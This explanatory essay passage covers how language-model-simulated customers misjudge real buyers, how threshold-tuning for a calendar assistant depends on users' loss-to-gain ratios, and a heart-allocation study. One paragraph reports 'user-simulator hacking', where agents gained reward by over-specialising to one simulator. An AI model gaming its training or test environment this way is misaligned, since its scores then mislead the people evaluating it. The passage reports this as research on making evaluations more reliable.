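Simulated users who converse realistically may still not make realistic decisions. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examined 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulation represented eventual buyers well. Among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The share that seemed to be weighing up the purchase was 21.9%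 for real messages and 40.1% for simulated ones.

Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the overall bias, but mostly by making it underestimate buyers' interest. It still couldn't predict which buyers would walk away. Tests of a calendar assistant on simulated customers like these would rarely include someone who turns it off for good, so its designers could easily set l too low.

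### Why a simulated test can confirm a mistake

Suppose a simulated user has l equal to g, but for real users l is three times g. A designer who tunes LookOut on the simulation will choose a threshold of 0.5, and a test on the same simulation will find no regret. The right threshold for real users is 0.75, and if g is 1, each window opened at p = 0.6 loses them 0.6 units on average. Adding a million simulated messages would only make the designer more confident in the wrong threshold, because the tuning and the test use the same wrong ratio of l to g.

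Systems can also learn the quirks of a particular simulator, which *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls "user-simulator hacking". Agents earned higher rewards sooner when they trained with a simulator whose replies varied little. *LOGIGEN* interprets this as over-specialisation, and more varied replies reduced the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with two simulators of different sizes. Early in training, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. This pattern was within the margin of error throughout and disappeared later in training, so it is only weak evidence.

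One remedy is to test on simulators that weren't used in training. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a purpose-built simulator also improved with nine other simulated users, which suggests that they hadn't just learned to suit one simulator. But all nine were language models, and if language models in general are too patient, the nine tests could give the same misleading result about people. Testing with a modest number of real users would be a better check than adding another simulator.

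### How wrong the values can be

None of these tests gives an exact value for l/g, but LookOut rarely needs one. A designer can work backwards and find the range of l/g over which a decision stays the same, then check whether real users fall inside it. Opening the calendar is better than doing nothing when

l/g < p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.6 the limit is 1.5. The default table has l/g = 1, so the system opens the calendar, which is the right decision for anyone whose ratio is below 1.5. The table below applies this limit to the 100 invented users from the earlier section on averages. Of these users, 35 have a ratio of 0.25, 20 have 1, 20 have 3 and 25 have 4.

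| p | Default decision | Right for users whose l/g is | Users in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Leave closed | above 0.11 | 100 |
| 0.3 | Leave closed | above 0.43 | 65 |
| 0.6 | Open | below 1.5 | 55 |
| 0.7 | Open | below 2.3 | 55 |
| 0.9 | Open | below 9 | 100 |

For messages that score 0.1 or 0.9, the designer doesn't need to worry about the values. Research on real people is worth doing for messages in between, where nearly half the users may want something else. The limit also depends on how accurate the classifier's scores are. If users want the calendar for only half of the messages that score 0.6, the limit falls from 1.5 to 1.

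How much the users outside the range lose matters as well as how many there are. If LookOut can ask first, asking is best at p = 0.6 for ratios between about 0.56 and 3.4, which includes only 40 of the 100 users. But asking leaves the 35 most eager users only 0.33 units worse off each than opening the calendar would, and the 25 most reluctant 0.08 units worse off each than silence would. Opening the calendar unasked would leave each of those 25 a full unit worse off.

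To find out where real users fall, the designer needs only one question per person: if 60 of 100 such messages called for the calendar, should LookOut open it for all of them or none? Suppose 200 randomly chosen users get this question, 170 answer and 150 of them say "all". Whatever the other 30 think, between 75% and 90% of the 200 are on the same side as the default. Limits that narrow are possible because so few people abandon a single question. Some answers would change on another day, but mostly among users whose ratio is near 1.5, who lose little either way. (Boerstler and colleagues point out that this comfort isn't available for kidneys, because the patients care about the result even when the person choosing is indifferent.)

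In the heart study's simulation of 2019 transplants, Zilberstein and colleagues' policy achieved 95% of the best possible utility by participants' average weights, and the current US policy achieved 66%. Those scores use the same weights that guided the new policy, so they can't confirm the weights. But the new policy also gained 5.57 more years of life per heart, about a third of the range the study considers, and did better on four of the other five objectives. Its only disadvantage was that hearts travelled 121 miles further, about an eighth of the range. A person would prefer the current policy only if they gave distance at least 2.7 times as much weight as life years, and participants on average gave it about a ninth as much. If the simulation is right, even the 22 people who left would probably prefer the new policy.

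The new policy's advantage over a simpler one is less certain. The simpler policy, which gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life, achieved 92% of the best possible utility. It did slightly better than the new policy on life years, but its transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups were 5.4 and 3.3 percentage points lower. Someone who gives either group about an eighth as much weight as life years would prefer the new policy, and someone who gives them no weight would prefer the simpler one. The average participant gave each group about a quarter as much weight as life years, but weights varied widely, so a larger and more representative sample could change the result.
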